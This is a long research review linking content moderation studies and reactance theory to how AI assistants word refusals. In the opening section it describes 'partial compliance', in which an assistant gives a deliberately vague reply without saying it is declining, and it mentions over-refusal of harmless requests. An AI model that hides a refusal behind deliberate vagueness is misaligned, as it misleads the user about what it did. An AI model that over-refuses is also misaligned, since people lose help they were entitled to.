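# What content moderation experiments suggest about how AI assistants should phrase refusals

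## Removed posts, refused requests and the theory of reactance

Content moderation is how online platforms decide which of their users' posts stay up, who sees them, and what happens to the people who wrote them. Platforms can delete a post, make it harder to find, label it or write to its author, and social scientists have measured how people respond. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude similarly train them to turn down some requests. Any reply that does not deliver what the user asked for is a refusal. Research on how people respond to refusals is newer and smaller, so moderation research is an obvious place to look for advice on wording them, though it is less clear how much of that advice applies to AI assistants.

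A man falls out with his neighbour over a hedge, writes eight rhyming lines that call the neighbour a drunk and a cheat, and posts them on the town's forum, whose rules forbid personal insults. Another man, with the same quarrel and the same opinion of his neighbour, asks an AI assistant to write eight such lines for him. Throughout this section, the first man is the poster and the second is the asker.

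### What the two men can meet

| Term | What happens | What the man reads |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Moderators take the published verse down, and nobody can see it | "We removed your post." |
| Hiding | The verse stays on the site, but few people or none come across it | Often nothing |
| Flag | The verse stays up with a visible mark on it | "This post may contain a personal attack." |
| Warning | A message tells the poster that the verse breaks a rule or may bring a penalty | "Your post insults another person. If you do this again, we may suspend your account." |
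| Delayed removal | Moderators delete the verse after it has been up for some time | "We removed your post," four days later |
| Direct refusal | The assistant declines and gives neither a reason nor an alternative | "I can't help with that." |
| Explained refusal | The assistant declines and states its reason | "I can't help with that, because the verse would insult a real person." |
| Redirection | The assistant openly declines and offers something related | "I can't write insults about your neighbour, but I can help you write to him about the hedge." |
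| Partial compliance | The assistant talks about the subject in general terms and never says that it is declining | "Comic verse about neighbours usually takes one small habit and exaggerates it." |

The wordings were invented for this example. The refusal styles come from *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which adapts three of them from earlier research and adds partial compliance. The paper defines partial compliance as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". Someone who gets such a reply may think that the assistant misunderstood the request or isn't much good at verse.

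Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) define "partial compliance" differently in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They count a reply as partial compliance only if it delivers a recognisable part of what the user wanted, such as two of the eight insulting lines. They would count general remarks about comic verse as non-compliance. The term is always used here as Zheng and colleagues define it.

Li and colleagues sort the reasons given in refusals into lack of ability, the developer's policy, and ethics, meaning that the request is wrong or harmful. One of their sample sentences, an ethics-based refusal, closely fits the asker's case: "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone." Drawing on the linguistics of politeness, they argue that each reason places responsibility on a different party. If the assistant pleads inability, the fault lies with the assistant; if it cites its guidelines,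 with the company; if it cites ethics, with the man who asked. They coded what assistants wrote and did not ask users how it felt, so they are predicting readers' reactions rather than measuring them. A refusal can also be a mistake. If the neighbour himself had asked for a rude verse to read out at his own birthday party, turning him down would be an over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request.

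Among the moderation terms, "flag" is the most confusing. Many papers use it for a reader's complaint to the moderators, and others use it for the label that readers see on a disputed or sensitive post. Here, a flag is always the visible label, and the complaint is a report. A reader may report a post, and the forum may then flag it. A warning can appear before anything is posted, as a prompt over the draft. Forums don't always give a reason when they delete a post. When they do ("We removed your post because it insults a named person"), the message is a removal explanation, and researchers can study its effect separately from the effect of the deletion.

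### How reactance works

Psychological reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, offers an explanation for why the wording matters even though the verse is gone or unwritten either way. When someone threatens or takes away a freedom that people believed they had, they experience reactance, which combines anger, counter-arguing and an urge to get the freedom back. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) describe this process as a sequence in *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on the theory.

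It starts with a freedom, meaning something the person knows he may do and feels able to do. The poster has written what he liked on the forum for years. The belief is essential: as Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, points out, a freedom that a person does not think he has cannot come under threat, and its loss arouses nothing. (Whether the asker ever thought of an insulting verse from an assistant as something he was free to have is therefore a real question.)

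Next, something threatens or eliminates the freedom. An outright ban eliminates it, while anything that merely makes the behaviour harder, including an attempt at persuasion, threatens it. A warning threatens the poster's freedom and deletion eliminates it, at least for this verse on this forum. The theory predicts a stronger reaction when the freedom matters more to the person, when the threat is more severe, and when nothing else would meet the same need. A poster with a second town forum should therefore mind less, although Rosenberg and colleagues note that researchers have hardly tested this last prediction.

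The poster then gets angry and argues against the removal in his head: everybody knows the neighbour drinks, the moderator is the neighbour's friend, and worse posts stay up every day. In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen compared four models of this reaction in two experiments, with messages about flossing and student drinking. Reactance could be counter-arguing alone, anger alone, both with separate effects, or a mixture of the two whose effects cannot be told apart. The mixture model fitted the data best, and Reynolds-Tylus lists many later studies with the same result.

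Finally, the person tries to restore the freedom. He can do it directly by posting the verse again. Researchers call it a boomerang effect when a message produces more of what it opposed, and Rosenberg and colleagues cite American students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21 and made them underage. He can also do it indirectly, by disparaging the moderators, encouraging other people's insults, or growing fonder of the verse. Someone whose request an assistant has refused can restore the freedom directly by rephrasing the request until the assistant accepts it.

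People tend to be more motivated to restore a freedom when doing so looks moderately hard, and less motivated when it looks impossible. This makes behaviour logs hard to interpret, because a poster who goes quiet after a deletion may have accepted the rule or may just have given up. However, repeated threats could also increase reactance. Under a proposal called the "reactive spiral", a person who is still reactant from one threat is more sensitive to the next. If that is right, the fifth refusal in an afternoon would provoke more reactance than the first, even with identical wording.

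### How researchers measure it

Brehm thought that nobody could measure reactance directly, and for decades researchers made little effort to try. Instead, they inferred reactance whenever a message backfired, which made the theory hard to disprove. Dillard and Shen introduced scales for measuring it in 2005, and most studies now use some version of them.

Researchers measure perceived threat by how strongly participants agree with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me" and "The message tried to pressure me". *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a web-based trial, reused these statements. For anger, participants rate how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry the message made them. Counter-arguing takes more work to measure. Participants write down what they thought while reading, and trained coders split the text into single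 thoughts, discard feelings and irrelevant thoughts, and count the negative thoughts that remain. Many researchers now skip this and have people rate their own thoughts as favourable or unfavourable. *Informing drinkers*, a study of British alcohol labels, used an even shorter measure, a three-item scale on which people rate whether a health warning is manipulative, overblown and annoying.

The separate threat scale helps distinguish reactance from other annoyance, which anger ratings alone can't do. Reynolds-Tylus observes that a message may annoy people for reasons that have nothing to do with freedom, such as bad grammar or an ugly font. The problem is worse with refusals, because someone who asked for a verse and didn't get one would be annoyed whatever he believed about his freedoms. Zheng and colleagues measured frustration after each reply, as a feeling of being blocked, disappointed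 or annoyed, but their questionnaire had no scale for perceived threat. A high frustration score therefore fits reactance and plain disappointment equally well.

There is good support for the theory's two-step process, in which perceived threat is followed by reactance. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) found that this process outperformed its logical alternatives in an online experiment with 955 people. The experiment dealt with advice between individuals, where the theory had been used less than in public campaigns. The participants were would-be advisers, and those who felt more reactance at a request for help gave worse advice.

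### How large the effects are

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (online June 2025, print January 2026), a meta-analysis by Zixi Li and Jingyuan Shi, has the best single set of numbers. It pools the results of 33 studies of persuasive messages from 2005 to 2024. Most of the comparisons are between forceful and mild wordings of the same advice. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation; *k* is the number of effect sizes behind each figure.

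| Relation | Correlation | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful wording and anger | 0.21 | 28 |
| Forceful wording and negative thoughts | 0.17 | 25 |
| Forceful wording and reactance overall | 0.20 | 53 |
| Anger and persuasion | −0.23 | 42 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −0.18 | 39 |

A correlation of 0.20 is modest. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the forceful version will be more reactant than a randomly chosen reader of the mild version about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The effect on persuasion through anger is smaller still. If forceful wording acted only through anger, its effect could be estimated by multiplying the link between wording and anger (0.21) by the link between anger and persuasion (−0.23), which gives about −0.05. Even that may be too large, because it assumes the whole link between anger and persuasion is causal. The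 experimenters randomly assigned only the wording, and people who disliked the advice to begin with would be both angrier and harder to persuade. Whether a message stressed the gains from following the advice or the losses from ignoring it made no significant difference to reactance.

*Ditch the directives*, an account of the study from the researchers' own institution, Hong Kong Baptist University, reports that forceful wording provoked more reactance in text-only messages than in richer formats such as video, and more when the message concerned something people do repeatedly. Both conditions are relevant to forums and AI assistants, because removal notices and refusals are mostly plain text and posting is a habit.

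*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and found broadly the same pattern, though results varied considerably between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, Petrova's (2026) report for the psychology news site PsyPost, describes the link from reactance to failed persuasion as consistent but "relatively weak". It also reports that the number of forceful features in a message ("musts", exclamation marks and statements that the reader has no choice) did not predict how strongly people reacted. This suggests that platforms can't count on calming users just by removing imperatives.

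People also differ in how they react to the same wording, which an average doesn't show. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory aroused more reactance than one calling it voluntary, but only among participants who were already prone to reactance.

These experiments are of limited use here because the participants read advice about drinking, smoking or flossing and could then do as they pleased. The results measure the effect of tone on people who remain free to choose, whereas a deleted post stays deleted however kindly the notice is worded.

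*Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* (Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas, 2015) reports an experiment that comes closer to a flat refusal. In it, 57 students in Salzburg imagined telephoning about an apartment. In one version the landlord interrupted the caller, said that students would not get the place, and hung up. In another he also interrupted, but then apologised and explained that he had had bad experiences with student tenants. A control group imagined getting the apartment. On a scale from 1 to 5, self-reported reactance averaged 3.84 without the explanation and 3.78 with it, against 2.19 in the control group. Anger followed the same pattern. Only heart rate distinguished the two refusals. It rose at once when the landlord gave no reason. When he gave one, it stayed near the control group's level while the students were reading and rose later, while they were answering questions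 about him.

The result supports Brehm's original claim that a justified restriction can still arouse reactance, but it doesn't show that reasons are useless. With about nineteen students in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from giving reasons. The comparison with the control group also doesn't isolate reactance, because those students got the apartment and some of the gap must be the other students' disappointment at not getting it.

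### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose the forum changes its removal notice and wants to know whether the new one "works". That could mean at least four things.

**Keeping the rules afterwards** refers to behaviour, specifically whether the poster breaks the rule again in their next posts. For someone whose request an AI assistant has refused, the nearest equivalent is whether they drop the request or reword it and try again.

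**Judging the decision fair** means forming an opinion about one event. Much of the research here concerns procedural justice, which is how fair people think the way a decision was made and communicated was, whatever the outcome. Someone whose post was removed may accept a rule against insults and still resent that nobody told him which line broke it.

**Trusting the system** is an expectation about the future, for instance that moderators will treat users alike or that the assistant will give a straight answer next time. A user can think a refusal was appropriate and still come to doubt that the assistant will help with any sensitive request.

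**Return use** is whether the man keeps using the forum or the assistant, or comes back to it after a break. For this measure, it matters a lot whether researchers observed him coming back or asked him if he would.

The four can move in different directions. If the town has only one forum, the poster may return to it daily without trusting it at all. A poster who leaves in disgust breaks no more rules there, so a forum that counts only violations will record his departure as an improvement. Zheng and colleagues found that ratings of a reply's ethical appropriateness were distinct from people's emotional responses to it. They measured future use by having participants rate their intention right after reading each reply, and they did not ask about trust directly.

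### Three ways of finding out

In a **randomised trial**, chance decides who receives the treatment. The forum could toss a coin each time it deletes an insulting verse and send the writer an explanation if the coin lands heads. Because only the coin toss determines who gets an explanation, any later difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the explanation. The platform has to cooperate, and the trial shows the effect only for that forum and that notice.

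Forums don't want to decide at random whether to leave vicious posts up, but a **regression discontinuity** can help estimate the effect of deleting them. Suppose software scores each post from 0 to 100 for insult, and the forum deletes everything from 80 upwards. Posts that score 79 and 80 are practically the same, and so, on average, are the people who wrote them. If posters' later behaviour jumps at exactly 80, deletion is the likely cause, provided that nothing else switches on at that score and posters can't steer their posts to just under the line. Even then, the method measures only the effect of deleting borderline posts, and the effect on people who wrote something far more insulting may be quite different.

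In a **vignette experiment**, people imagine the event, as they did in the landlord study. Zheng and colleagues used a similar method, showing each of 480 American participants eight requests with ready-made replies and a motive to adopt. For a request for classic jokes, the motive was either to fill a light-hearted coffee-table book or to find material that could offend people. The style of refusal changed participants' ratings. Vignette experiments, like field trials, usually assign versions at random, so their comparisons can be just as clean. But participants may not react as they would to a real event. Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that participants stayed in their assigned role, and a student who imagines a rude landlord is not actually left without housing. Vignettes also provide no later behaviour to observe, so they can measure judgements of fairness, trust and stated intentions,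 but finding out whether people follow the rules or return to a service requires data from people who really had something deleted or refused.

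## What people do after deletion, hiding, reports and late removal

Some of the best data on people who actually had something deleted come from Facebook. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) covers 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. The team had access to the scores Facebook's software gives comments because Cheng worked at Meta, Facebook's owner.

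### Just above and just below Facebook's line

Each score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely a comment is to break Facebook's rule against violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above the lower of two thresholds, so readers saw them only if they switched from the default view to "All comments". It deleted comments that scored above the higher threshold, leaving no sign of them for other readers, and sent the authors a warning. If an author had a recent violation, Facebook also blocked them from posting for 24 hours.

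The researchers used a regression discontinuity, comparing what followed comments just above each threshold with what followed comments just below it. The score didn't settle every case, because a reader's report could get a low-scoring comment deleted and other systems could leave a high-scoring one up. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. Suppose (with invented numbers) that crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowers later violations by 0.05 per person. Crossing it changes whether a comment is deleted in only half of cases, so the effect of an actual deletion is 0.05 divided by 0.5, or 0.10 fewer violations per person.

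The table gives the main results. "Violations" are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, "first-time offenders" are people with no recent violation, and "short threads" are those with 20 or fewer comments when the borderline comment appeared.

| Outcome | Average just below the deletion line | Change caused by deletion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders: comments and posts, 7 days | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
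| First-time offenders: comments and posts, 28 days | – | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) |
| First-time offenders: violations, 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| First-time offenders: violations, 28 days | – | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |
| Short threads: later comments | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
| Short threads: later violations | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |

In the first week, deletion cut first-time offenders' violations by about half and their commenting by about a third, so part of the drop in violations could have come from people commenting less. By day 28, violations were still clearly down, but the drop in comments was no longer distinguishable from zero. If people had kept writing 4.6 fewer comments every week, they would have written about 18 fewer by then, and the interval around the estimate excludes a drop that large. The researchers therefore conclude that deletion deterred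 people from breaking the rules but not from commenting.

I would hold the first half of that conclusion a little more loosely than they do.

Most of the drop in violations (0.12 of the 0.19) came in the first week, and someone who had only learned which words trigger the software would count as reformed. Repeat offenders, who also got the 24-hour suspension, showed a similar drop in violations (0.28 over 28 days).

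In short threads, participants other than the deleted comment's author also committed 0.88 fewer violations after a deletion, probably because they had one less provocation to answer. Fear of punishment doesn't explain the drop, since they couldn't see that Facebook had deleted anything. Deletion had no significant effect in longer threads, perhaps because few readers see any one comment among so many. The estimates for longer threads are also very imprecise, with an interval for later comments that runs from 83 fewer to 169 more.

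Hiding had almost no effect on later violations. Among 723,278 first-time offenders near the threshold for hiding, violations over the next week changed by 0.007 per person, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.026, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result. Facebook did not warn people when it hid their content, and many probably never noticed.

The deletion result is harder to interpret because Facebook always paired deletion with a warning, and the warning may account for much of the effect. Comments just below the deletion threshold were already hidden, so the study compares deletion plus a warning with hiding, not with leaving the comment alone. The results also cover only comments near that threshold.

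### The hours before a deletion

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Volunteer moderators delete comments by hand, usually reply with the reason and how to appeal, and may ban someone temporarily after a third deletion within six months. For *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues obtained the moderators' records of 22,788 deleted comments.

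Across 2,752 deletions, people whose comments were deleted had been breaking the rules increasingly often beforehand and did so less afterwards. They also swore less, commented more often and changed more people's minds. But this before-and-after comparison can't show that the deletions caused the improvement, because someone who has just written an unusually angry comment may calm down whatever the moderators do.

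To separate the two, the researchers used a method they call delayed feedback. In about 40% of cases, moderators took more than two hours to delete the comment, and some commenters kept posting in the meantime. Suppose a man insults someone at noon, comments elsewhere at one, has the insult deleted at two and comments again at three. He wrote the one o'clock comment before he was punished and the three o'clock comment afterwards. He might have cooled down in those two hours anyway, so the researchers paired him with a second man who also wrote a bad comment at noon but had it deleted slightly later, at half past three. The second man's comments at one and three both came before his deletion, so any change between them comes from time alone. Subtracting his change from the first man's leaves the effect of the deletion.

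The researchers found 775 such pairs for comments in other discussions and 1,139 for comments in the discussion where the original violation occurred. In both sets, deletion reduced violations in the next comment. The researchers found no convincing evidence that deletion caused the other improvements, which were less swearing, more persuasive arguments and longer comments. They couldn't use the method to test whether deletion changed how often people commented.

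Despite its name, the delayed feedback design does not measure the effect of delay. The researchers matched people whose waits were as similar as possible, so the study does not show whether people take a late deletion better or worse than a prompt one.

It also looks at only one comment on either side of the deletion, and it includes only people active enough to comment in between. These people broke the rules more than other affected users. It excludes anyone who left after the deletion. Srinivasan and colleagues report that people who had a comment deleted left the forum at somewhat higher rates than other members, even after allowing for how active they had been. The researchers ask whether delaying the notice might keep more of these people, but they did not test this.

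### What late removal costs readers

*Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer simulation in which artificial users post and repost messages over a follower network taken from Twitter. A small share of the messages is illegal, and the researchers varied how long the simulated platform takes to delete those.

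When the average delay was under nine hours, deletion cut the amount of illegal content, the number of times users saw it and the number of users it reached by roughly 95 to 100%, compared with no deletion. With an average delay of one day, views and reach fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, deletion made no meaningful difference, because nearly everyone who was going to see the message had already seen it.

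The researchers used records that platforms file under the European Union's Digital Services Act to estimate how long illegal content stays up. Of the content that platforms eventually deleted, half was gone after about 4 days on TikTok, 21 days on Facebook and 198 days on YouTube. These estimates are rough, because a second way of fitting the same records gave about a year or more for every platform. Platforms say that they usually act within 24 hours of being told about content, so most of the delay seems to come before anyone notices it. Legal deadlines can't shorten that part of the delay, and the researchers warn that tight deadlines leave moderators less time to judge a case properly.

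The simulated users don't resent a deletion, learn from it or leave because of it, so the model can't show how deletion affects authors. A real author may well mind losing a post more after four days of likes and replies than within a minute of posting it, but neither this study nor the ChangeMyView study measured that.

### Reporting hateful posts at random

Researchers outside a platform can randomly choose which posts to report, though not which ones it deletes. For *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) collected 6,000 tweets over two months, nearly all containing slurs about disability and the rest denying the Holocaust. He randomly assigned each tweet to be reported to Twitter or not the day after it appeared.

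Reporting a tweet raised the likelihood that Twitter deleted it within three weeks from about 2% to about 3.5%, an increase of 1.4 percentage points, or 66% in relative terms. Twitter also imposed penalties that outsiders couldn't see, such as temporarily locking an account. For 6.6% of the reported accounts, Twitter told the researcher that it had found a violation, although no penalty was visible.

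People whose tweets were reported showed no clear change in behavior. Their estimated time on Twitter rose by 7.5% and the hateful share of their tweets fell by 1.8%, but neither change was statistically significant. There was also no sign that they deleted their posts or made their accounts private. But the people they had been replying to spent an estimated 10% more time on Twitter, or about ten minutes a week. Where human raters judged the tweet to be an attack, the increase was 13%. (ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022), the researcher's later summary, puts it at 13 minutes a week.) The time estimates are based on the number of tweets and likes, because outsiders can't observe time on Twitter directly.

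The finding on authors shows that reporting a hateful tweet doesn't change its author's behaviour much on average. It is weaker evidence about deletion, because Twitter left most of the reported tweets up. With so few tweets removed, the benefit to the people attacked looks surprisingly large. If it came entirely from penalties on about 8% of reported authors, each penalty would have had to add about two hours a week to the time an attacked person spent on Twitter, when that person had been spending less than two hours a week there. Either Twitter penalised many more accounts than Jiménez-Durán could see, or the estimated benefit is too high.

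### Hiding offensive posts from the neighbours

Nextdoor is a social network where people join under their real names and talk to neighbours. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, ran two randomised trials of 100,000 members each to test what happens when the platform hides offensive material from half of the members.

In the first trial, which began in August 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after someone had reported it and software had predicted that moderators would vote to delete it. Views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. Most people had read the comments before anyone reported them, the problem Truong and colleagues simulated. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared and hid the offensive ones from the newsfeed, which cut views of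 offensive posts by 95%.

The filter didn't change how often people visited in either trial. In the first, members with the filter averaged 25.3 sessions over the next 30 days and members without it 25.0, and the gap had been slightly larger before the trial. In the second, the averages over 60 days were 12.0 with the filter and 12.2 without it. The filter also didn't change how much people read or posted, or how much offensive material they wrote. The one exception was that the comments people saw in the second trial were slightly less toxic on average, which is close to what the filter was designed to do. The samples were large enough to detect very small effects.

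Grüning and Katsaros argue that the stronger second trial rules out a weak filter as the explanation. That is only partly convincing, because there was so little to hide. Offensive posts made up only about one in 1,700 post views among members without the filter in the second trial. Removing 95% of something so rare could easily leave people's habits unchanged, and the result might differ on a network with more abuse. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues concluded from another field experiment that platforms do face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and increasing engagement.

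The trials are also weaker evidence about authors than they first appear. They randomised which members saw offensive posts, not whose posts Nextdoor hid, so an author in either group could have a post hidden from half of the neighbourhood. Grüning and Katsaros's finding of no change in offensive posting is therefore about people who saw less of it from others. The Facebook study remains the better evidence on people whose own comments a platform hides. Grüning and Katsaros give a good reason why hiding had no effect in that study. Facebook tells authors when it deletes a comment but not when it hides one. They suggest hiding a post and telling its author, but they did not test this.

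### Whether the authors come back

On Facebook, people whose comments were deleted went back to commenting within weeks, and on Twitter, people whose tweets were reported never stopped tweeting. The evidence from Reddit is less reassuring. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) followed 9.3 million Reddit users through 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. All of these users had received a message about the deletion that mentioned them by name. At least three-quarters never had another post moderated, but that includes anyone who stopped posting.

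The researchers scored each user from 0 to 1 for withdrawal, meaning an unusually steep drop in posting, and for resistance, meaning an unusually high rate of further violations. Compliance was the extent to which a user did neither. After deletions for harmful or illegal content, withdrawal averaged 0.145, resistance 0.097 and compliance 0.765. For formatting mistakes, withdrawal averaged 0.081 and compliance 0.878. One would expect higher compliance when the fix is to add a tag to the title.

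How much people withdrew also depended on who moderated them. They withdrew least after a message from a bot, more after one from an individual moderator, and slightly more again after one from an account shared by a team of moderators. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see a bot's message as applying a rule and a person's as passing judgement. That may be right, but the gap could also arise because bots probably handle the simplest cases. It persisted within each type of violation, but the types are broad enough to include both trivial and serious offences.

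There is also reason to doubt that deletion makes people post less, because they are more likely to be moderated in a busy week than in a quiet one, and their posting would tend to drop afterwards anyway. In his ProMarket summary, Jiménez-Durán writes that most earlier observational research found that moderated users became less active, while studies better able to isolate cause and effect found no change or a brief one. The Facebook results fit that pattern. On present evidence, one deletion on a large platform has little effect on the author's activity beyond the first couple of weeks. A small forum may lose more activity, since its members can leave it and keep using the rest of Reddit.

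### When people push back

None of the studies so far found the defiance that reactance theory predicts when someone loses a freedom. Two others did.

On Wikipedia, automated programs called bots undo or correct edits. *Psychological Reactance to the Algorithmic Management of Online Expressions* (Gu, Yin and Rai, 2026) examined 17 million versions of more than 70,000 articles on American politics, written by 2.89 million contributors between 2001 and 2010. After a bot moderated content on the subjects an editor usually worked on, that editor's contributions tended to become more politically slanted. The association was stronger among editors with strong political leanings and after repeated moderation. It was weaker when the bot acted outside the editor's usual subjects and among editors with more experience of sensitive topics.

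This is close to what the theory predicts, since people should react most when the freedom matters most to them. However, Gu and colleagues inferred reactance from the edits without asking anyone how they felt. A political quarrel might lead an editor both to attract more bots and to write more slanted text.

The second study, *Social Media Moderation and Content Generation* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), examined temporary bans on all posting at Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. After a ban ended, users wrote more answers, but the answers were worse. They were shorter, more negative and more subjective. They also matched the questions less well, according to *Badges, Bans and Building Better Behavior* (2026), a summary from Purdue University, one of the researchers' universities.

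*Social Media Moderations, User Ban, and Content Generation*, an earlier conference version by Zhang, Wei and colleagues, describes the method behind this result. They tracked 34,258 active users from September 2020 to January 2021, about a fifth of whom received a ban, typically lasting between a day and two weeks. They compared the change in banned users' output with the change in everyone else's over the same weeks. In models designed for counts, banned users wrote about 12 or 13% more answers afterwards, and the increase was no longer detectable by the seventh week. Purdue's summary reports 12.7 more answers in six weeks, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.63 answers a week among active users. The figure may have been meant as 12.7%.

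Some of the extra answers could be a backlog from the days of the ban, but a backlog is unlikely to last six weeks or make the answers more negative. In contrast, users with a badge or with answers that Zhihu had highlighted posted less after a ban, and their answers were better. Reactance theory doesn't straightforwardly predict this, because these users presumably care most about being able to post. The researchers point out that these users also have the most to lose by defying the site, which should dampen the reaction under the theory. The theory could therefore have explained either result.

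Bans also drive people away, and counting answers only from those who stay can miss this. Zhang and colleagues cite a descriptive study of Wikipedia in which 18% of users who had been blocked broke the rules again and 30% left for good.

The size of the loss may partly explain why people on Facebook and ChangeMyView comply while people on Wikipedia and Zhihu push back. Someone whose comment is deleted can still write another, but a ban removes every way of taking part, and a bot that keeps correcting someone's edits on their favourite subject comes close to that. Belonging to the community also seems to help, judging by the badge holders on Zhihu and the experienced editors on Wikipedia.

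The researchers also measured different things. On Facebook and ChangeMyView they mainly counted violations, while on Wikipedia and Zhihu they looked at slant and quality. A person can write slanted or bad-tempered answers without breaking a rule, so a Facebook user who became sourer but stayed within the rules would have looked like a success. However, *Balancing Acts*, a study of deleted posts on Reddit, found that people whose posts were deleted went on to break fewer rules and to write posts that earned more upvotes. It suggests that people learn from deletions, including from seeing other people's posts deleted.

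The two studies that found defiance differ on the effect of repeated moderation. On Wikipedia, it was associated with a stronger reaction, as the "reactive spiral" would predict. On Zhihu, the reaction was strongest after the first ban and had largely faded by the third. One possible reason is that users are less surprised by a third ban, while an editor whose work a bot keeps undoing still expects each new edit to stay. Another is that the angriest Zhihu users had already left before the third ban.

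## Field trials of warnings and of how they are worded

Facebook's warnings always came with a deletion, so their separate effect is unknown. Randomised trials of messages avoid this problem. In most of them, the post stays up and researchers randomly choose which users receive a message, so the groups differ only by a few sentences of text. Some trials also compare several wordings, and wording is the part of moderation that an AI assistant could use in its refusals.

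### Suspension warnings from strangers

In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues warned Twitter users that they might lose their accounts. In the summer of 2020, the researchers identified thousands of new accounts that had used hateful words, saved lists of their followers, and waited to see which accounts Twitter would suspend. This left 27 suspended accounts and 4,327 followers who also used a hateful word in at least 3% of their tweets. The warning was believable because each of these followers had followed an account that Twitter had just suspended.

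The experiment randomly assigned the followers to a control group or one of six warning groups, each of roughly 600 people. The warnings were public tweets from accounts with about 100 followers. Each named the suspended account, gave hateful language as the suspected reason, and warned the recipient that they could be suspended too. The six texts were a stronger and a weaker version for each of three qualities: how much the recipient would lose by being suspended, how credible the threat was, and how legitimate the warning seemed. In the low-legitimacy version, for instance, the sender claimed not to know much about Twitter.

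Together, the warnings lowered the share of tweets with hateful words by 0.7 percentage points over the following week, from an average of about 7%, which is a relative fall of 10%. Someone tweeting at the sample's average rate would have gone from about 4.1 hateful tweets that week to 3.7. The team found no lasting effect. They counted hateful words from a fixed list, so a person who switched to an unlisted insult would appear to have improved.

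Yildirim and colleagues didn't vary politeness under that name. The closest test in their trial may be the pair of tweets written to differ in legitimacy, since they concede in a footnote that "problematic" or "offensive" might describe the difference as well as "legitimate" does. The high-legitimacy tweet had the largest effect, a fall of perhaps 15 to 20%, and this pair showed the widest gap between its two versions. But none of the differences between versions was statistically significant, and every prediction the team had registered about them failed. On authority, they cite earlier Twitter experiments in which messages had more effect when they came from accounts with more followers.

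The two tweets about what users would lose if suspended were the least effective, and neither had an effect distinguishable from zero. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language rather than by frightening them. The results fit that explanation, but the groups were so small that the differences between them could easily be noise.

Hateful language did not increase after a warning in any of the team's tests. This counts slightly against reactance theory, since threatening someone's account clearly threatens a freedom. However, the warnings came from a stranger with no power to suspend anyone. The team says that people might react differently to an official warning from Twitter, which they had no way of testing.

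### Empathy, consequences and humour

A 2021 trial by Dominik Hangartner and colleagues tested three kinds of reply on 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages. Some users got an appeal to empathy, which described how such tweets feel to the people they are about. Others got a warning of consequences or a joke, and a control group got no reply. The appeal to empathy raised the chance that people deleted their tweet by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced the number of xenophobic tweets they posted over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ on something, and both effects are small by the usual rule of thumb. Warnings and jokes had no consistent effect.

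Hangartner and several of the same researchers then tested which kind of empathy works. In the winter of 2021–22, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*) replied publicly to xenophobic tweets within 24 hours, using accounts that people ran by hand. The analysis covers 2,102 users, most of them probably in the United States. The table gives the wording of each reply, in which the researchers changed the group's name to fit the tweet.

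| Reply | Wording | Users who deleted their tweet within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.1% |
| Disapproval | "I understand you're angry, but you shouldn't use language like this." | 6.6% |
| Imagine being the target | "Consider how hurtful it would be if you were an [Asian-American]..." | about 8.3% |
| Remember being attacked | "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter." | about 9.5% |
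| Hear about a friend | "My [Asian-American] friend" gets tweets like this, and "they hurt every time." | about 8.3% |

The last three percentages are converted from the standardised effects in the paper. The figure for the three empathic replies together is 8.7%, clearly above the control group's 5.1%. The disapproving reply was not clearly better than no reply. The trial doesn't establish that empathy works better than disapproval, because none of the three empathic replies differed significantly from the disapproving one. The disapproving reply was also gentle. It acknowledged that the person was angry, then said that Twitter is nicer when people are respectful. Nobody in the trial got a rude or threatening message, so the trial compares only mild tones.

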